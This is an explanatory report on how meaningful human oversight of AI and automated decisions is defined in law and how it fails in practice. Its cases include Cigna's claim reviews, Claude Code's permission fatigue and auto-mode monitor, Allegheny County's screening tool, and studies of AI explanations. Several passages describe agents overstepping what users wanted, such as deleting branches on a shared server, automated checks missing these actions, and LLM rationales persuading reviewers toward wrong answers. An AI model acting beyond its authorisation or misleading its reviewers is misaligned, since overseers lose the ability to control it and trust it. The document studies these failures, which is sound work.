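Of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, abilities (a) and (c) address what the overseer knows, (d) and (e) address her power over the outcome, and (b) touches on self-control. The list omits her intentions and whether she would dare to use her powers. It also omits time, although a reviewer with two minutes per case may be unable to exercise any of the five abilities.

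Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for police, migration, border control and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone being detained.

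The word "separately" matters here, as the EDPS's account of the "four-eyes principle" suggests. If a second person reviews the first person's decision, that decision can influence their own. Two people who assess the case at the same time, without seeing each other's answers, are less likely to repeat the same mistake. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree did not by itself show that either had assessed the case independently.

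### What deployers must provide

When a provider builds an override button into an AI system, only the deployer, such as a benefits office, can appoint the person who will use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

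The Act does not specify how much competence, training, authority or support a reviewer needs. In the benefits office, competence presumably means knowing both the benefit rules and the system's weaknesses. Training could be a half-day course or a month of supervised casework. Authority has to mean at least that a reviewer's override takes effect without a manager's consent, since otherwise it would only be a suggestion. "Support" is the vaguest of the four and potentially the most useful, because a court or regulator could read it as including enough time, access to files and protection from reprisals.

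The third paragraph of Article 26 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. An office that assigned one reviewer to 1,000 cases a week could therefore argue that staffing is its own decision. But the same paragraph does not release the office from its duties under the provider's instructions, and a provider could set a maximum caseload in those instructions.

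Deployers also have to monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. For a reviewer who has discovered the problem with part-time jobs, the duty to suspend could be more useful than her override button, since it gives her employer a legal reason to listen. But the Act does not give her the power to suspend the system herself.

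### Does the AI Act only make oversight possible?

Critics object that Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight but not to ensure that it works. A system can satisfy much of the article with clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, even if the person overseeing it approves everything. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. They fear that oversight will become an empty shell, with people watching over systems they neither fully understand nor control. Green argued more broadly against relying on human oversight in government.

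Article 14 is only half of the arrangement. According to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools, and deployers must then assign people with the competence, training and authority to use them. A software company cannot know how many cases a benefits office will give each reviewer, so it would make little sense to hold the company responsible for the reviewers' workload.

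Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives deployers a duty to provide for human oversight in the workplace, but that duty is to appoint suitable people. It sets no target for the share of errors those people must catch, and it does not expressly require deployers to test them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who holds the authority, but not whether that person has the skill or support they need or has ever used their authority.

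A deployer that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. McClune (2026) therefore goes too far on enforcement in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, which complains that "nobody says" how to do human review or enforce it. But each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office may have less to fear than a bank.

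The EDPS gives a better idea of how a deployer could comply in substance. Its paper recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures and explains which kind of error does more harm. Reviewers need criteria for a good decision when a case has no objectively right answer. The time for review should depend on the task, because judging whether a photograph shows a traffic offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving.

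The EDPS also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or too close to the organisation. Organisations would have to justify their use of a system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it and involve several people in decisions. They would also publish the results of tests of their human oversight and disclose whether it is genuine or merely symbolic. Publishing test results would address the critics' main point, because an organisation would have to show how well its reviewers perform and could not rely on their job descriptions.

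### Dates, guidelines and standards

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

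- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Older systems may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new law clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempted such systems unless their design changed significantly, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. A claimant whose payments depend on an existing system could therefore wait years for these protections. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to her case.

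The Commission could use the delay to explain what "necessary competence" and "necessary support" mean. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk but not how to oversee them. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines that the Commission planned for 2026, on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes its consultation on a questionnaire for the assessment, which some deployers must prepare.

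Technical standards matter more to providers because a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. A standard on human oversight could therefore decide in practice what Article 14 requires. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting these standards for several years, largely in committees that outsiders cannot follow. The EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up this problem in November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

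### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

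The Act puts the regulators' word "meaningful" into law but does not define it. Whether human involvement counts as meaningful matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now broadly allows fully automated decisions unless they use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a decision without meaningful human involvement must still tell people about it, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

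Before the Act, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers must have actual influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. In June 2025 the ICO announced it would update its guidance on automated decisions to reflect the new law.

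### California's three-part definition

California has written the most concrete legal definition of a real human reviewer. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. "Substantially replaces" means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

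Human involvement requires a person to do or have three things:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement sets California apart from Article 14 of the AI Act. A provider can comply with Article 14 by enabling a reviewer to interpret and override the output, even if she never does. In California, she has to carry out the analysis. A recruiter who knows how the software ranks applicants and may depart from the ranking does not count if he approves it without reading the applications. His employer would then have to follow the rules on automated decisions, including those on notice and opting out.

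The definition still leaves room for shallow review. It sets no minimum time per case, so a recruiter who skims 200 applications in an hour could claim to have analysed them. It also applies to businesses, not to government offices.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US military

The US Department of Defense applies a much looser standard to weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has said in international talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment can vary with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon.

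A commander may exercise judgement in this sense by choosing when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, and no person has to approve each strike. The benefits office would meet a comparable standard if its head decided carefully which claimants the system should assess, even if nobody reviewed the results. The directive has firmer requirements elsewhere. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the weapon's interface, see the weapon's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.

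DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the military should stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. His more serious objection is that these terms set no threshold for the quality of the human's contribution. He would make "meaningful human control" the standard for finding, selecting and attacking targets, and believes the Department already applies something close to it, though disjointedly.

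### The tests side by side

In the table, "no" means that the test's wording does not mention the point, though a court might still consider it. Only the EDPS's recommendations, which are not law, mention all five points.

| Test | Time | Information | Competence | Authority | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, regulators' guidelines | No | All relevant data | Yes | Yes | Actual influence on the result |
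| SCHUFA ruling | No | No | No | No | Whether the decision "draws strongly" on the score |
| Uber ruling | No | No | No | No | More than a symbolic act |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Understanding the system and its output | Only for biometric identification | Only for biometric identification | Ability to override, reverse or stop |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | No | Yes, with training and support | Yes | No |
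| UK Act of 2025 | No | No | No | No | "Meaningful" involvement, undefined |
| ICO's description | No | All available input data | Yes | Yes | Actual influence on the decision |
| California's regulations | No | Output and other relevant information | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Yes | Only as authority to change the decision |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Understandable interface and system status | Trained operators | No | Ability to activate and deactivate functions |
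| EDPS recommendations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

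## Time and workload

Suppose the reviewer in the benefits office spends 30 hours a week, or 1,800 minutes, on cases. If she gets 1,000 recommendations a week, she has 1.8 minutes for each, and if she gets 10,000, she has under 11 seconds. A proper check might take 12 minutes, because she has to open the file, compare dates and sometimes call the claimant. At that rate she can check 150 cases a week, which is 15% of 1,000 or 1.5% of 10,000. To check every case, the office would need seven reviewers for 1,000 recommendations and 67 for 10,000.

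Objecting also tends to take longer than approving. In the earlier example, each override requires a 20-minute form, which uses up the time she had for 11 other cases. The more errors she finds, the further she falls behind. Because the quickest way to catch up is to approve the remaining cases unread, being careful early in the week may lead her to rubber-stamp cases later.

A hurried look at every case can correct more errors than a careful check of a few. In the earlier example, the reviewer examined all 1,000 recommendations and corrected 14 of the 50 errors. If she instead spent 12 minutes on each of 150 cases chosen at random, those cases would contain only seven or eight errors. Even if she noticed every one, she would correct about four, assuming she was as likely to object and her objections were as likely to succeed. For careful checks to work better, she needs some way of knowing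 which cases to check. Hurried review also fails at 11 seconds per case, because she can hardly open a file in that time.

### Cigna's claim reviews

The American health insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of illnesses for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment. The program is simpler than most of what people now call AI. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the mismatches to its own doctors.

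In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that these doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A doctor who used to work there said that a batch of 50 took only ten seconds.

Cigna's doctors did not review claims thoroughly because the company had not designed the process for that. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that paying small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Signing denials in batches made it worthwhile to reject these claims. Muney said that reviewing each one manually would require many more doctors. Hiring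 them would have cost Cigna much of what the system saved.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also rejected the claim that its doctors denied requests without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

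Reviewers who are given more time may still not have enough. A later ProPublica report, republished by PNHP, described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Although that is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, doctors complained to a colleague that they could not do the job well in four minutes.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In March 2025 a federal judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed, since Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed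 the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

One of the three remaining named plaintiffs withdrew his claims in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides then proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the suit can cover other patients, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna faces a similar suit in Connecticut and says that suit rests on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

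### The reported 20-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as targets for bombing. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes an intelligence source who said that staff were often only a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, just to make sure the person was male.

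Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male might catch a woman mistaken for a suspect, but it could not show that a man had no connection with either group. To catch that error, a reviewer would have needed different evidence as well as more time.

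The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted in The Conversation, it said its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reported that the army also denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and said that its tools help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. But analysts could still approve targets in 20 seconds if they have no time to follow the rule on independent examinations.

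The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker than the evidence about Cigna. ProPublica had internal records of how many claims each doctor handled, but the 20-second figure comes from an anonymous source and can't be treated as an average for the whole army. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that any such haste probably came from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. If so, a longer minimum time per target would address only part of the problem.

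### Agents that ask permission for every step

Overseeing an AI agent can be a heavy workload for one person, even on a single task. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions, each user instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. A typical session had about four instructions, so a user might be responsible for some 40 actions, although not all of them required permission.

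Most of these requests are harmless, and after approving dozens of them, people tend to stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, also observe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

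Earlier in 2026, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they accepted 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

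A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands deserve approval. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. This suggests they read plans more closely than routine commands, but they may also find more to dislike in a plan.

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

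Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about five out of six testers let the command through even at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may have cared less because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. A single dangerous command is also hard to catch among many safe ones. Anthropic ran the study and used it to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

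### Do experienced users stop supervising?

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users may have stopped supervising the agent.

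New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic thinks users change their method as they gain experience. Beginners approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, this would be a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

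The higher interruption rate among experienced users suggests that they don't simply stop watching. But it rose by only four percentage points, and The Decoder concluded from the same data that these users don't intervene much more often. Their turns may also contain more work. In Anthropic's later study, the agent took about 5 actions per instruction in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. If new and long-standing users followed the same pattern, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This comparison is rough because long use is not the same as expertise.

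Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings steer beginners towards approving each step. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise, since users can test the result before releasing it. By contrast, a caseworker whose agent has summarised a claimant's documents would have to read the documents to check the summary.

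Anthropic's figures for other companies' agents give more reason for concern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Both are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The data are consistent with a real change in how people supervise, but they do not show that watching works better than approving each step. Showing that would require knowing how many harmful actions users stopped and how many they missed. Testers who approved each step caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven, so watching would not have to catch many to do better. But it can help only if the user is looking and the action is slow enough to stop.

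### Limiting the number of cases

The benefits office could time some careful reviews to check whether 12 minutes per case is realistic, then limit each reviewer to 150 cases a week. It would then have to hire more reviewers or have the system recommend stopping fewer payments. Hiring costs money, and with fewer recommendations, some people who no longer qualify will keep receiving payments. If the office did neither, a reviewer in the loop would build up a backlog, and with a reviewer on the loop, more payments would stop without review.

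A limit gives reviewers time but doesn't ensure that they use it well. Mitchell and colleagues also propose training people to recognise signs of fatigue, rotating them before their attention fades, and adding deliberate pauses at important points. Rotation requires more trained staff and pauses slow the work, so an organisation that bought an AI system to save time may be reluctant to adopt either measure. Spatola recommends evaluating whether a task leaves room for scrutiny under time pressure, which would at least expose an impossible caseload before anyone relies on the review.

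### Sorting by risk

If the office cannot check every recommendation, it can rank them and give the reviewer the 150 that are most likely to be wrong. A good ranking might put 40 of the 50 errors among her 150 cases, while a random selection would include only seven or eight. The office could also rank cases by the harm an error would do, so that she reviews the case of a family about to lose its whole income before that of someone losing a small supplement.

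But a ranking can miss the same cases as the system it is meant to check. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors concern people with two part-time jobs, and the system is confident about all of them. If the office sorts by the system's confidence, these cases go to the bottom of the list. The reviewer might receive 27 of the other 30 errors and none of these 20. Her good results on the cases she sees could then convince the office that its review is working.

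Sorting works better with evidence that the decision system did not use. HMRC's early employment check, for example, could contradict a conclusion drawn from travel records. A second AI model is less of a safeguard if it resembles the first or relies on the same data.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. It allows low-risk actions, such as reading files, and has a model check riskier ones. If the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and prompts the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a comparable feature in OpenAI's Codex that passes approvals to a separate reviewer agent.

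An early version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, the checking model, itself a version of Claude, identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

The experiment with paid testers suggests that people may not fill this gap. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands were apparently hard for both to detect, so adding the testers' judgement would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

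### Random sampling

Random sampling can reveal errors in cases ranked as low risk. The reviewer could check the 120 riskiest cases and use her remaining 30 checks on cases chosen at random from the other 880. If all 20 errors about part-time jobs are among those 880, she has about an even chance of finding at least one in a week. Over four weeks with similar lists, the chance is about 94%. Finding one would give her a reason to look for others like it.

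Random sampling means she does not review the last 30 cases on her ranked list. If these contained two errors, she would miss both, while her random sample would turn up on average slightly less than one error of any kind, so that week's results would be worse. Sampling is worthwhile only if someone uses what she finds to correct the system or the ranking, since most people with two part-time jobs will never be in her sample.

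The sample also has to remain random. If a manager lets reviewers swap difficult cases for easy ones, the estimated error rate will be misleadingly low. Each sampled case needs the full 12 minutes, because hurrying through the sample would repeat the original problem on a smaller scale.

### Asking less often about more important things

An agent could ask a person to approve its plan and then only the steps that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public interface appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would make 8 requests in 1,000 actions, and a person could give each one proper attention. In the benefits office, an agent might collect documents and draft letters without asking, but need approval to send a letter or stop a payment.

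This also depends on how well the software sorts actions. If it wrongly classes an action as reversible, the user never receives a request. Some harm also comes from a series of steps that each look minor, such as copying a claimant's records into a shared folder and later giving an outside company access to it.

Approving an agent's plan gives people less control over what the agent does than it seems to. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In an incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A useful request for approval before the deletion would have listed the branches, explained where they were and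 warned that the deletion was permanent.

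## What the reviewer can see

A reviewer with 12 minutes for a case will still miss an error if she has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Suppose the system in the benefits office recommends stopping a woman's payment because she has been abroad for ten weeks and has no recent earnings at home. The reviewer could study that reason for the full 12 minutes without discovering that the woman's employer reports wages late. The recommendation and the reason are based on the same incomplete records, so they are consistent with each other even when both are wrong.

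### Information that can contradict the system

To find an error, the reviewer needs information that could contradict the system. The original evidence can show that the system misread something. If she opens the travel records, for example, she may notice that the system counted one trip twice. But the records won't show that the woman went abroad with the office's permission to look after a sick parent. The system never had that information, and the reviewer may have to telephone someone to get it.

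Knowing the system's limits helps her decide what to check. If the office has told her that the system misreads the income of people with two part-time jobs, she can add up those incomes herself. The system's certainty ratings can guide her too, since a recommendation rated 55% certain deserves more attention than one rated 99% certain. These ratings are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about nine in ten recommendations rated 90% certain turn out to be right. Even then, they may not reflect a fact that is missing from the data. A system can give a very high rating to the conclusion that a woman has no earnings when her employer hasn't reported them.

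Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Independence is a matter of degree. If two government databases take their figures from the same late wage reports, the second is a poor check on the first, whereas a payslip from the claimant would be a good one.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of data points about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that a child will be removed from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the removal score for any child was 18 or higher, the tool labelled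 the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

A technical fault then caused database queries to return zeros for parts of some families' histories, so the tool calculated their risk scores from incorrect data. Most of the scores were still close to correct, but some were far off.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. To study cases where the worker had a choice, they left out reports without a score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation.

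The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely afterwards. They did not follow the wrong scores to the same extent:

- Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label because of an error.
- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30% of the others.
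- When a report should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The reviewers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. More than half of the wrongly labelled reports still led to an investigation, although some of those families may have needed one for other reasons.

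The investigations give some evidence that the workers disagreed with the tool for good reasons. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

These workers could compare the score with the information from the call and with the county's records, where the family history that the tool had read as zero was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had displayed the data behind the score, workers might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

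The study is retrospective, so it cannot separate the effect of the records from that of experience or of the calls. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have calculated with correct data, but the correct score could also misjudge a child's risk. A worker might also have investigated without realising that the score was wrong, simply because the caller described something alarming. The workers apparently corrected many individual decisions without finding the fault that caused the errors, and somebody would still have had to repair it.

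### Do explanations help?

Many AI systems now explain their outputs, for example with a list of the factors that counted most, a heat map laid over a photograph, or a paragraph from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study of overreliance on AI, noted that the evidence on whether explanations help people judge AI recommendations had so far been disappointing. When an AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw explanations still made worse decisions on average than they would have made without the AI.

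An explanation helps a reviewer find errors only if it tends to look different when the system is wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. If 90% of both the correct and the wrong ones came with convincing explanations, the 100 with unconvincing explanations would include about five errors, no more than a random 100. But if 90% of the correct recommendations and only 30% of the wrong ones came with convincing explanations, 130 would have unconvincing explanations, and 35 of those would be errors. At 12 minutes each, the reviewer could check all 130 in a week.

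A written explanation from an LLM may not differ in this way, because the model can argue fluently for either answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025; first circulated as a Harvard Business School working paper in 2024). They had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw an LLM's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

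In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on the latest version of the paper, which found that the recommendation alone improved the evaluators' decisions but adding a rationale removed the benefit. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that the rationales were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

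*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Okoone, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both groups that saw its recommendations, compared with 54% among people who did not see them. If those figures are right, the rationales harmed decisions mainly by changing which recommendations people followed, and an organisation that tracked only the overall override rate might not notice. A panel of four experts determined which decisions counted as correct, but whether an early idea is promising is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements.

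### Skin images and written reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 people without medical training each judged 12 skin images as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI also judged every image, always getting ten right and two wrong. Each participant saw the AI's answers in one of four formats. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with participants' judgements without AI.

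| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. It did best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects were the same at other levels of accuracy, it would do worse than the answer alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

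Participants became more accurate overall by following the AI more often, which does not show that they had become better at checking it. With its help they reached 75.8% accuracy across all formats, while the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time, so they could have done better still by following it every time. For an organisation that employs a reviewer to catch the AI's errors, the cases where the AI is wrong matter most, and the written explanations did the most harm in those cases.

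This is partly because an LLM received the AI's answer and wrote reasons for it. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the explanation described the mole's shape as if it met the criteria for cancer. Participants without medical training could not easily tell that the description had been fitted to the answer. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that these participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

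Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who benefited from written explanations whether the AI was right or wrong, although they did best with the answer alone. Their task was much harder because they had to name the disease from a long list of possibilities. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong suggestion could not lower their accuracy much. This may partly explain their resistance to the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its answer before giving their own. This is one argument for cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers form their own view first.

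### When an explanation is easier to check than the task

Another medical experiment gave a more favourable result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Those who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning from an LLM were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not clearly improve accuracy compared with working without AI.

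Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes. But asking the model to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) with the reasoning and 15 (75%) without. Some of the radiologists' advantage may therefore have come from better advice. After the researchers adjusted for experience and other differences between the doctors, the advantage over the short answers was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

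The effort of checking an AI's answer helps explain why results vary so much. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford, people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when the mazes were hard. Checking whether a marked path runs through a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* contrasts this kind of task with an earlier reading test, in which checking the AI's summary and explanation took as much work as reading the passage and people tended to accept the AI's answer. Spatola points out that people also need a reason to make the effort.

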